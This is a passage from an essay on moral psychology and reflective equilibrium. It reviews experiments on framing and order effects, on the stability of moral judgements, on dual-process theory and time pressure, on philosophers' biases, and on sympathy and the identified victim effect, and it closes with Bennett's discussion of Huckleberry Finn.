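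In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe 2025), the philosopher Joshua Knobe offers a different interpretation of framing effects. He reports having three intuitions about the disease problem at once: the certain option seems right in the first version, the gamble seems right in the second, and it seems impossible that the right answer could differ between them. At least one of these intuitions must be wrong, but all three persist, much as a visual illusion does after people know it is an illusion. If he is right, framing effects are evidence of inconsistency rather than instability. People would still have false intuitions, but the errors would be easier to correct, because someone who notices that her steady intuitions conflict can look for the one to give up, as reflective equilibrium requires. This would be much harder if her intuitions changed every time she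 consulted them.

### The same question a week later

Some people would change their answers even if the question stayed the same. Rehren and his co-author measured this by asking 288 people, most of them British, to judge six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). Six to eight days later they judged the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names altered, and 14% of their verdicts had changed.

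The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the first ratings perfectly predicted the second and 0 that they didn't help predict them at all. On average, 49% of the ratings for a dilemma changed. The 14% that reversed a verdict by crossing the midpoint of the scale moved by an average of 3.6 points, so most of these people were not just giving ratings near the middle both times. Still, 46% of participants did not reverse their verdict on any of the six dilemmas.

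These results help to interpret the Mazda experiment. If many people reverse their verdicts when nothing has changed, some will probably switch in the direction opposite to a framing effect, and *x* will be greater than zero. Demaree-Cotton's 22% could then be about right for the share of judgements that the order determined, but too low for the share that were unstable. To separate the two, an experiment would have to compare people who see two different frames with people who see the same frame twice.

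To test whether people had changed their minds for good reasons, the researchers brought participants back for a third round, again about a week later. A change made for a good reason should usually last, but people who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were much more likely than others to reverse one again. People who scored highly on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their verdicts. When asked directly, 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their minds, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals.

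Good reasons are therefore unlikely to explain most of the changes, though this evidence does not rule them out. A person who sees strong reasons on both sides might also go back and forth. The researchers considered whether people had become more confident, but later ratings were no more extreme than earlier ones. Most of the reversals came from many people who each changed their minds about one or two dilemmas, rather than from a few erratic participants. Careless answers may explain some reversals, although the researchers excluded participants who failed an attention test.

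The philosopher James Andow has argued that changes in the strength of an intuition matter even when the rating doesn't cross the midpoint and the verdict stays the same. When intuitions conflict, people usually keep the ones they hold most firmly. If Oona's confidence in her beliefs had depended on the day or on the wording of a question, for instance, her theory of justice would have depended on them too.

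### Smells, dirt and disgust

Other experiments kept the moral question the same and changed the room in which people answered it. Some psychologists reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly when they sat near a foul smell or at a dirty desk. If the effect were large, moral intuitions would depend heavily on surroundings that people don't think to check.

Later research does not support such a dramatic conclusion. McDonald and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, which found that disgust affected moral judgement less than many moral psychologists had claimed. Knobe goes further, arguing that repeated failures to replicate such studies show that small changes in people's surroundings do not radically alter their moral judgements. On this view, psychologists were wrong to treat the effects of smell and wording as signs of the same instability,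 because only the effects of wording have been replicated.

These experiments concern disgust unrelated to the act being judged, so they do not show whether people are right to condemn an act because the act itself disgusts them.

### Which judgements held up

The order in which people read the trolley cases affects their verdict on the switch much more than their verdict on the push. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, presented five trolley cases either from most to least acceptable or in reverse. When the most acceptable case came first, 32% of people said that the trolley should not be turned onto the side track, compared with 68% when it came last. For pushing the man, the figures were 76% and 80%. Each group had only 25 people, but Lanteri and colleagues found the same pattern: 94% of people approved of throwing the switch when they judged it first,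 and 78% did when they judged it after the push.

The verdict on the push also seems fairly stable over time. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, reports on the 241 people who completed all three rounds of the stability study. Between the first two rounds, 11% reversed their verdict on pushing the man, and 6% did so on killing a patient for his organs. The highest figure was 20%, for diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one, which closely resembles the switch case. Not all verdicts on direct killing were as stable as the one on the push, since 17% reversed theirs on cutting a fellow hostage's throat to save the rest of the group.

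Thomson's verdicts fit the pattern, since she changed her mind about the switch but not about the push. Singer and Greene can accept all of this evidence and still say that the reluctance to push is a bias. The experiments are a bigger problem for anyone whose theory relies on the judgment that throwing the switch is permissible, because that judgment can change with the case people read just before.

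Changing a single word in the question makes little difference. *Wording effects in moral judgments* describes an experiment in which people judged 15 stories using one of four words: "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". They were slightly more likely to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy. These differences are not clearly mistakes, since an act can be wrong without being forbidden.

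Judgments about general principles may be less sensitive to order than judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran experiments, included in Demaree-Cotton's table, in which people without an academic background judged pairs of cases in different orders and then judged three general principles. One principle was that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The order of the cases changed support for each principle by no more than 8 percentage points, but changed several of the comparisons between cases by 11 to 16 points. This lends some support to Huemer's preference for abstract intuitions, though these principles are not the formal ones he trusts most. Training in philosophy does not seem to help, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that philosophers were no less subject to order and framing effects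 than non-philosophers.

Some intuitionists, such as Ross, could accept all these results about verdicts, because they claim only that people know which features of an act matter morally. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, tested whether framing affects intuitions of this kind. He did not consider his results a strong defence of intuitionism, but he concluded that critics now have to show that such intuitions are too sensitive to framing.

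These intuitionists face another problem: some experiments found surprisingly little agreement with supposedly self-evident claims about what matters morally. The philosopher Hossein Dabbagh suspected that participants had read more into the claims than was intended. When he repeated two experiments with especially low agreement and took simple steps to prevent this, many more people agreed. His result suggests that some apparent disagreement comes from misunderstanding, but even widely shared intuitions could still change with framing.

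Most of this research uses dilemmas that psychologists designed to be difficult, so it may exaggerate how unstable everyday moral judgements are. Demaree-Cotton notes that in research outside ethics, framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong opinions or a personal stake in the question. She expects the same of ordinary moral questions with clearer answers. The intuitionist Russ Shafer-Landau says that no change of wording or context would shake his belief that torturing and humiliating a child is wrong, and his claim is hard to doubt.

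Rehren tested whether people's answers to dilemmas are unusually unstable by comparing them with answers to a moral questionnaire, which included statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." The rates of reversal were similar, although he had expected answers to the dilemmas to be less stable. Depending on the topic, 13% to 20% of people reversed their answers to the questionnaire, compared with an average of 14% for the dilemmas.

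However, about two and a half years passed between rounds of the questionnaire, but only about a week between rounds of the dilemmas. If judgements of dilemmas change as much in a week as opinions on general statements do in years, they may well be less stable after all. Many of the statements are also controversial, including one about whether it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. We can therefore learn little from either set of questions about judgements that almost everyone shares, such as that it is wrong to kick a dog for fun.

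## Experiments that make people think longer

People might answer a moral question differently after a few minutes than after a few seconds. Experimenters can test this by hurrying some people and slowing others down. Finding out whether the slower answers are better takes different evidence, because thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

In arithmetic, it is easy to tell both whether someone's answer has changed and whether it has improved. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) gives the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents for the ball, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents, so anyone who changes their answer from 10 cents to 5 has improved it.

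Nobody can check a verdict on the footbridge case in this way. De Neys warns that slow thinking does so well on such puzzles that people have come to assume it is correct by definition. Slow thinking can go wrong even in arithmetic. The psychologists Sian Beilock and Marci DeCaro asked people whether calculations such as (32 − 8) ÷ 4 leave a remainder. Some people worked through each step, while others took a shortcut, since calculations with only even numbers often leave none. On tests where the shortcut gave the right answer, people with lower scores for cognitive capacity did better, because those with higher scores were more likely to calculate step by step and risk a mistake.

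### Greene's dual-process model

Most experiments on thinking time and moral judgement test Greene's dual-process model. As Rehren explains in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (2024), the model distinguishes quick, effortless and unconscious thinking from slow, effortful and conscious thinking. According to the model, quick thinking tends to produce deontological judgements, which people naturally defend by appealing to rights and duties, while slow thinking tends to produce utilitarian ones, which people naturally defend by comparing costs and benefits.

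According to the model, most people have a strong immediate reaction against pushing the man off the footbridge and rarely override it. The switch case causes a weak reaction or none, so more people approve of saving the five. The model therefore predicts that extra thought makes people more willing to sacrifice one person, and that haste or distraction makes them less willing. Greene also makes the philosophical claim that people should often trust the slow process more, but these experiments test only the psychology.

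The first evidence came from two brain-scanning experiments, with nine people in each, that Greene and colleagues published in 2001. They compared "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge with "impersonal" ones such as the switch. Brain areas that researchers then associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active during personal dilemmas, while areas they associated with working memory were more active during impersonal ones. People were also especially slow to approve of a personal harm, as one would expect if they first had to overcome an emotional reaction.

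Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the scans compared dilemmas rather than answers, so they do not show that people who approved of the push used different brain areas from people who disapproved. In 2009 the psychologist Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the timing result depended on only a few dilemmas, in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the harmful act.

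A later experiment separated utilitarian answers from counterintuitive ones by adding dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one. *Cold or calculating?* classed an answer as intuitive if at least 12 of 18 independent judges chose it when asked for their unreflective opinions. Sixteen people then judged both kinds of dilemma in a scanner. Kahane (2012) reports that the differences in brain activity depended largely on whether an answer was intuitive, not on whether it was utilitarian. This suggests that the footbridge case had made utilitarian judgement look more effortful than it is, because the utilitarian answer in that case is also unpopular.

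In 2008 Greene and colleagues tested the model by asking 82 participants to judge dilemmas, sometimes while distracted by a search for digits. If utilitarian judgements take effort, they should become rarer under distraction. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports that they did not. However, distraction slowed utilitarian judgements by an average of 0.75 seconds and did not affect the speed of deontological ones. Greene and colleagues took this as evidence that utilitarian judgements depend more on controlled thinking. Some later studies did find fewer utilitarian judgements under distraction.

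### Time pressure

In 2011 the psychologists Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig published two experiments that supported Greene's model. In one, with 67 participants, they limited the time for answering. In the other, with 80, they told some people to answer as fast as possible and others to deliberate carefully. People who had to answer quickly gave more deontological answers in personal dilemmas with a strong conflict, but speed made no difference in impersonal ones.

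Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the others had to wait 35 seconds before they could answer. Two of the dilemmas were the switch and the footbridge. The other two were about diverting deadly fumes from a room with three patients into a room with one, and about throwing an injured person, who would die anyway, out of a sinking lifeboat. Greene's model predicts lower figures for the people who had to hurry:

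| Share who called the sacrifice morally right | Within 35 seconds | After at least 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| **Average** | **49%** | **45%** |

The difference between the averages is small enough to be due to chance. The largest difference was in the footbridge case, where people under time pressure were more willing to push the man, the opposite of what the model predicts. Tinghög and colleagues also tried to tire or distract 143 Swedish students, in some cases by having them remember seven-digit numbers, and again found no significant difference overall between them and 168 others.

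The 35-second limit may have been long enough for people to think. To check that time pressure had worked, the researchers gave other people a choice between two bowls of jellybeans, where drawing a coloured one would win a prize. The large bowl contained more coloured jellybeans, but the small one had a higher proportion of them and so offered a better chance. Of those who had to choose within 7 seconds, 34% chose the large bowl, compared with 18% of those who had to wait. Because that limit was much shorter, the result does not show that 35 seconds kept anyone from thinking about the footbridge.

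Rehren combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Researchers in these studies had encouraged or hindered slow thinking by distracting people, tiring them beforehand, giving them instructions or puzzles, or controlling their time. On average, more thought made people more utilitarian by 0.06 on a scale like McDonald and colleagues' *d*. On a question that divides people evenly, this is a change from about 49% to 51% giving the utilitarian answer. The true average could plausibly be anything from zero to 0.12, which is still small. The average was also not statistically significant for personal dilemmas alone, where many researchers think the model should be easiest to confirm. But results varied a great deal, often within the same study, so the small average may combine effects in opposite directions.

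Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) also present evidence, in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, that people who reason more or better tend to give more utilitarian answers. This is compatible with Rehren's result. Good reasoners may have different first reactions from other people, so the correlation does not show that more time would change anyone's mind.

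### A fast answer followed by a slow one

To see which individuals change their answers after more thought, Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, asked each participant to answer the same dilemma twice. Comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one cannot show this. Participants gave the first answer within a strict deadline while trying to remember a complex visual pattern, which left them little capacity for reflection. They then had as long as they liked to think and answer again.

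De Neys reports that in the vast majority of cases, people whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer under pressure. If people reach utilitarian judgements by correcting an intuition, most of them should have rejected the sacrifice at first. Some may have hidden a change of mind to seem consistent, but that would not explain why so many people approved of the sacrifice before they had time to reflect.

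Greene now accepts that neither answer is reliably faster, but he still thinks they come from different processes. Part of his evidence is that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have weakened emotional responses, are far more likely to approve of sacrifices. On his revised view, both answers come to mind quickly, and people decide between them by thinking further. In *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, Christensen and Gomila (2026) argue that psychologists should move beyond the dual-process model altogether.

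Quinlan and Cohen object to how researchers classify the answers. Most studies count approval of a sacrifice as utilitarian and refusal as deontological. But people might choose at random, make a mistake, or reason in a way that is neither utilitarian nor deontological. If half of a group approves of the sacrifice, random choice would explain the result as well as two kinds of reasoning would. This objection applies to both Greene's evidence and much of the evidence against him, but not to the simpler finding that extra time has little average effect on how many people approve.

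When people change their minds, they sometimes become less utilitarian. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 female students in Japan about the standard trolley dilemma. Sixty-three students (52.9%) gave the utilitarian answer when they answered intuitively, 52 (43.7%) when they deliberated and 44 (37.0%) after a group discussion. At least 11 students therefore changed their answer between intuition and deliberation. The discussion may have given students new reasons, but it may also have pressured them to agree.

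*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but did not affect their sensitivity to consequences. People can evidently use reflection to support a rule against killing as well as to compare how many lives each choice would save.

### Reflection with and without an argument

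Most of these experiments gave people time but no new arguments or evidence. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene published an experiment that also gave people an argument. The participants read a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. Haidt had used this story to study moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a moral judgement they cannot defend.

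Paxton and colleagues then gave participants either a good or a bad argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The good argument was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because inbreeding causes birth defects, a risk the siblings had avoided by using contraception. The bad one was that the siblings had increased the amount of love in the world. The quality of the argument made little difference to people who answered immediately, but among those who had to wait two minutes, people who had read the good argument were more accepting of the siblings' behavior.

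The extra time made people more sensitive to the quality of an argument, which is better evidence of improvement than a general shift towards acceptance would have been. It does not show that those who came to accept the siblings' behaviour were right, because even the good argument is only a debunking argument.

In another experiment in the same paper, people gave more utilitarian answers after solving puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. According to Gouiran and Cova (2024), effects of this kind, and those of time pressure, have been hard to replicate.

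The philosopher Markus Kneer and colleagues tested whether reflection without a new argument changes people's intuitions about philosophical cases. They were responding to philosophers who dismiss surveys of intuitions on the grounds that only careful judgements count. In five studies with more than 1,800 participants, reported in *On Second Thought*, they encouraged reflection in ways such as making people wait or asking them to give reasons. People made the same judgements as under ordinary survey conditions. The cases concerned topics such as knowledge and what names refer to, so the results are only indirect evidence about moral intuitions, but they agree with Rehren's finding that a little more thought, by itself, changes little.

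### When giving reasons makes judgements worse

To show that reflection improves judgements, researchers need a standard other than the person's own later opinion. In a 1991 study, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler used expert opinion as that standard. Students tasted five strawberry jams from a much larger group that experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked. The five ranged from the best in the group to nearly the worst. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.55 for students who had not analysed their reasons.

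Wilson and Schooler suggested that people wrote down whatever reasons were easy to put into words and then changed their opinions to match. In 2000 the psychologists John McMackin and Paul Slovic found a similar effect. Giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like certain advertisements, but better at estimating the length of the United States coastline.

The reluctance to push the man off the footbridge might resemble either kind of task. If it comes from noticing something morally important that is hard to describe, people who have to explain it may talk themselves out of a correct judgement. If it comes from a reaction to physical contact, explaining it may help them see that their reluctance is a mistake. The jam study cannot settle this, because ethics has no panel of experts whose rankings everyone accepts.

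### Professional philosophers

Philosophers are the closest ethics has to such a panel, so researchers have tested whether training and reflection make their judgements depend less on irrelevant details. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which people judged pairs of cases. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* lists the participants as 324 philosophers, 753 academics in other fields and 1,389 people outside academia.

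Some of the pairs were trolley cases. Others compared equally reckless acts with different results, such as drunk driving that does or does not kill someone. A third set compared harming with failing to help, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and not offering one's own. The order affected all three groups to a similar extent. It even affected the philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, on which killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Of the philosophers, 62% supported the doctrine after one order of the trolley cases and 46% after the other.

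Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then gave reflection a better chance to help. It had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the switch case and one other trolley case, in random order. For half of them, the other case involved pushing a man off a footbridge, and for the rest it involved pulling a lever to drop him through a trapdoor. They then answered two versions of Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, one worded in terms of lives saved and the other deaths.

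Half of the participants were asked to reflect on arguments for and against their first inclination, and on how they might respond to variants of the case or to other ways of describing it. They also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took a median of 98 seconds over the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

The order of the cases still had a large effect. 24% of people gave the switch and the push the same moral rating when the switch came first, compared with 45% when the push came first. Wording also mattered. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble in the first disaster scenario they read when the question was about saving people, and 79% did when it was about deaths. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that training in philosophy or being told to reflect reduced these effects.

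Familiarity with the cases did not seem to reduce the effect of order either. The 77% of philosophers who said they already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, and the 40% who said their opinion on them was stable, were no less influenced by order than other philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases alike when the switch case came first and 56% did when it came second. That is a larger shift than among other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 specialists, so the difference may be due to chance.

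Reflection did change some judgements. People who had received the instruction were less likely to rate the two trolley cases alike (39% against 54%), but the order of the cases affected their judgements no less.

An order effect can come from trying to be consistent rather than from carelessness. Someone who has just condemned the push may notice that the switch also kills one person to save five, and may condemn it too. But the participants who received the instruction could have thought of such a comparison before they answered. The wording effect in the first disaster scenario is harder to excuse, because those participants had not yet judged a similar scenario with the opposite wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that people read "200" as "at least 200", because experts would know that the numbers were meant to be exact and the same wording had less effect when a scenario came second.

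The evidence about general principles is weaker. In the 2015 study, philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect was about the same whether the switch came first or second (59% and 62%), so the earlier effect of order did not reappear. But the choice of cases affected support for another principle. Of the philosophers who had judged the trapdoor case, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way to save others is better than doing so less personally, compared with 22% of those who had judged the push.

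### Longer reflection

The results surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who still suspect that enough expertise would protect someone from order effects. They do not expect, for example, that Thomson would judge the push and the switch alike when she saw them in one order and differently when she saw them in the other. She took 23 years to change her mind about the switch, and she defended her new view in print, where critics could respond to it.

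Ninety-eight seconds with a questionnaire is a poor test of the reflection that reflective equilibrium calls for, because it gives people no time to look up facts, try a principle on many other cases or hear from someone who disagrees. The experiments are therefore good evidence that pausing alone does little to correct an intuition, but weak evidence against reflective equilibrium. The results for philosophers are harder to dismiss, since many of them had already spent years with the relevant arguments, though a quick survey rating may be less stable than a conclusion someone has to defend.

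In a study published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, the philosopher Bradford Cokelet and Singer tested a somewhat longer process in university classes. They randomly assigned some students to read and discuss an argument against eating factory-farmed meat, and others to study a different moral topic. Some days later, 43% of the students who had studied meat said that eating it was unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Meat also fell from 52% to 45% of the first group's food purchases on campus, but the other group's purchases did not change. An hour or so of argument and discussion apparently did more than a short delay usually does. These results don't show whether the students' opinions improved, because that depends on whether the argument was sound.

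## Sympathy in experiments on giving and in historical cases

The argument against factory farming could persuade Schwitzgebel's students only if they already thought that suffering mattered. Few people need an argument for that, because when they see someone in pain, they feel sorry for that person and want the pain to stop. People often treat a stronger feeling of sympathy as a sign of a worse situation.

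Sympathy might reliably show people that suffering is bad even if its strength doesn't track how much suffering there is. Similarly, a smoke alarm can detect smoke reliably even though it is as loud for burnt toast as for a house fire.

### Birds, children and numbers

The best-known evidence on numbers comes from a study commissioned after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989. Exxon expected the government to put a price on the damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent it, so it hired economists to test whether such surveys work. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked visitors to two shopping malls about birds that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. One group read that a programme would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

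William Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test, but the three groups gave essentially the same answer. Kahneman and others have since quoted averages of $80, $78 and $88, or 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

Exxon had an obvious interest in this result, though Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, says the company did not influence the choice of topics or how the team conducted the studies. The design is a bigger concern, because each person saw only one number, and someone who reads "20,000 birds" with nothing to compare it to may not know whether that is a lot. Critics also noted that the questionnaire described even the largest number as only about 2% of the bird population, so all three losses may have sounded minor. Boyle notes that people seem more sensitive to amounts when a survey shows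 them several options together, as a shop does. It seems that people can take numbers into account when they compare options, but that a number alone has little effect on their feelings.

The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks the problem is worse than insensitivity to numbers. *Compassion Fade* (2014), which he wrote with Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues, uses its title term for a decline in both feeling and helping as the number of people in need grows. A 2005 experiment by the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov is a standard example. Participants read about either one sick child or a group of eight, all of whom would die without an expensive drug. Treatment would cost about $300,000 in either case, so the same money would save eight times as many lives in the group. When the children's names, ages and photographs were included, participants who read about the single child felt more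 distress and were willing to give more. *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), a review by Marcus Butts and colleagues, combined 95 samples totalling 13,259 people and also found that larger groups of victims tended to attract less help.

However, a much larger repetition of Kogut and Ritov's experiment, with 1,835 Americans, found no compassion fade. People imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much they would donate. Their offers and their ratings of distress and sympathy were neither lower nor higher for eight children than for one. The lack of any increase still supports insensitivity to number.

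Donations are also an imperfect measure of what people think. Someone can believe that eight deaths are eight times as bad as one and still offer $3 in either case, because that is all she can spare. Sympathy ratings are better evidence on this point, but a scale that stops at 7 can't easily record a feeling eight times as strong.

### One girl or millions of people

Slovic also took part in the most famous experiments on identified victims, who are specific people a donor can picture. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters contained statistics about hunger, including that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately. Others had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old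 girl from Mali, and a statement that the money would go to her. Half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics.

| Letter | Average gift without the lesson | Average gift after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. The average gift across both letters fell from $2.00 to $1.31. In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether people had taken the lesson as a hint that they were giving Rokia too much. Wording the lesson to say that donors give "less" to statistical victims, rather than "more" to identified ones, made no significant difference.

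Two further experiments used less direct methods than the lesson. In one, people who saw only Rokia's story gave an average of $2.38, while those who also saw the statistics gave $1.43. In the other, people did either arithmetic or a task about their feelings before they read the letter. Those who did arithmetic gave less to Rokia, but the task made no significant difference to how much people gave in response to the statistics.

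Small and colleagues conclude that deliberate thinking weakens existing sympathy but does not create it where it is missing. Loewenstein and Small (2007) generalize this into a theory that sympathy makes people care but is irrational, while deliberation is rational but does not make people care. The first experiment supports the theory less directly than one might expect, because people's ratings of how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt did not differ significantly between the four groups. Gifts followed feelings more closely among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (a correlation of 0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39). The lesson may therefore have left people's sympathy unchanged but made them rely on it less.

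These donors noticed an inconsistency and removed it, which is a small part of reflective equilibrium. But people can remove such an inconsistency either by giving less to Rokia or by giving more to the others. Small and colleagues admit that nobody knows the correct gift, so they do not claim that people gave Rokia too much or the others too little, but they do think the result was worse for the hungry. They also mention a study by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in which deliberation increased generosity. Participants decided whether people with AIDS deserved subsidised treatment. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for catching the disease. Without the distraction, liberals helped those patients as much as the others.

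### How much of the effect remains

Later research has found the identified victim effect to be weak. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 comparisons found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying victims and the help they received. If about half of people help overall, that is roughly the difference between 48% and 52% helping. The effect was somewhat larger when the appeal described a single identified victim (0.10), but appeals that identified a whole group drew slightly less help than appeals that identified nobody. The three largest studies found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants that found a correlation of 0.004.

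Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same data, found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and estimated the true average effect at 0.002. They also publicly registered a plan to repeat two of the experiments by Small and colleagues, and found no effect. The entry *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's online register of replications lists this as the only replication attempt on record, and reports that identifying the victim explained almost none of the variation in donations, and at most about 0.3%.

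There are two reasons not to conclude that the effect is zero. Maier and colleagues asked about imaginary donations, whereas Small and colleagues let people give away real dollar bills. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* also argues that the statistical method Maier and colleagues used pulls estimates towards zero, so an estimate near zero does not by itself show that the true effect is that small. A photograph of one poor child may still raise gifts a little, but the claim that it more than doubles them is no longer reliable. The claim that thinking makes people callous is also in doubt, because if Rokia gets no extra money in the first place, a lesson cannot reduce that extra amount.

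Public appeals for a single victim sometimes raise large sums. In 1987 people sent more than $700,000 for Jessica McClure, a toddler who had fallen into a well in Texas. Her case is famous partly because it is unusual, and psychology papers do not cite the many appeals for single children that raise very little.

Insensitivity to number has held up better than the identified victim effect, and it bears mainly on the claim that sympathy increases with the amount of suffering. A person who feels about as bad for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 cannot use that feeling to choose between programmes that would rescue those numbers. Sympathy may also respond to features that do not matter in themselves. Small (2010) notes that lasting poverty seems to move people less than a sudden disaster, although it may be just as bad to live with.

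The experiments show that a lack of sympathy is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. They don't show that people are wrong to think hunger is bad, which the experimenters and, as far as anyone can tell, the participants took for granted. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), a paper on genocide, Slovic points out that people make extraordinary efforts to rescue someone in distress, yet repeatedly ignore mass murder. He concludes that governments need laws and institutions that require them to act even when the public feels little.

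### When sympathy and principle conflict

Slovic wants principles to make up for weak feelings. But Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, argues from one fictional case and several historical ones that principles can also be much worse than the feelings they override. He uses "sympathy" to mean any kind of fellow-feeling, such as pity or a reluctance to hurt someone, and stresses that it is a feeling and not a moral judgement.

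The fictional case is Huckleberry Finn, a white boy from Missouri in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim, an enslaved man, escape down the Mississippi. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Finn's conscience starts to trouble him. He thinks he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm, and he is shocked to hear that Jim would steal his own children out of slavery. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Then Jim calls him the only friend he has, and Finn feels sick. When two slave-hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Finn tries to tell the truth but cannot. He lies, Jim stays free, and Finn despises himself for being weak.

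Bennett points out that all of Finn's reasons favor turning Jim in, with only a feeling on the other side. In her reply, *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), the philosopher Jenny Teichman takes this to mean that a victory for sympathy is also a victory of irrationality over reason. Other readers think Finn's concern for Jim is already a moral response, even if he has no words for it. If moral emotions can present the world as being a certain way, as Kauppinen thinks, Finn's sick feeling could be an accurate impression that betraying Jim is wrong.

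On Bennett's own reading, though, Finn is an odd example for anyone who wants to defend moral intuitions. It strikes him without any argument that helping Jim is theft, so his moral intuition supports slavery. He also sympathizes with Miss Watson, whom he thinks of as a poor old woman he is treating badly. Finn protects Jim because his feeling for him is stronger, and because Jim is within earshot of the canoe while Miss Watson is hundreds of miles away. If she had been the one calling across the water, Finn's sympathy might have led him to betray Jim.

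Bennett's first historical case is Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and ran the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised them for remaining decent after seeing hundreds of corpses lying together. He told his doctor, Felix Kersten, that the killing would be a great burden for him to bear, and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions. Bennett concludes that Himmler felt some sympathy for his victims and overrode it to follow a wicked principle. This may give Himmler too much credit, because the evidence is a speech meant to encourage killers and his doctor's recollections, and in the same speech he said he did not care whether other nations starved. If Bennett is right, however, Himmler's nausea was better evidence about the morality of the killing than his theory of race was.

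Jonathan Edwards, a theologian in eighteenth-century New England, had no such conflict. He argued that a punishment should be as bad as the crime, that a crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad, and that sinners therefore deserve to suffer forever. He also said that people in heaven would see the damned suffer and feel no pity, because they would know pity was not fitting. Edwards had apparently brought his feelings into line with his principle, so sympathy could not correct it.

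Bennett does not think that sympathy should always win. He thinks a mother should hand her sick child over to the doctor even if the child screams at the sight of him. He also thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that horror at particular incidents should not have turned a soldier into a pacifist. He considers principles useful partly because they keep people from acting badly when they are angry, depressed or selfish. But he thinks people should revise a principle if they cannot bear what it leads to. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, watched men die, and came to reject the idea that it is sweet and right to die for one's country.

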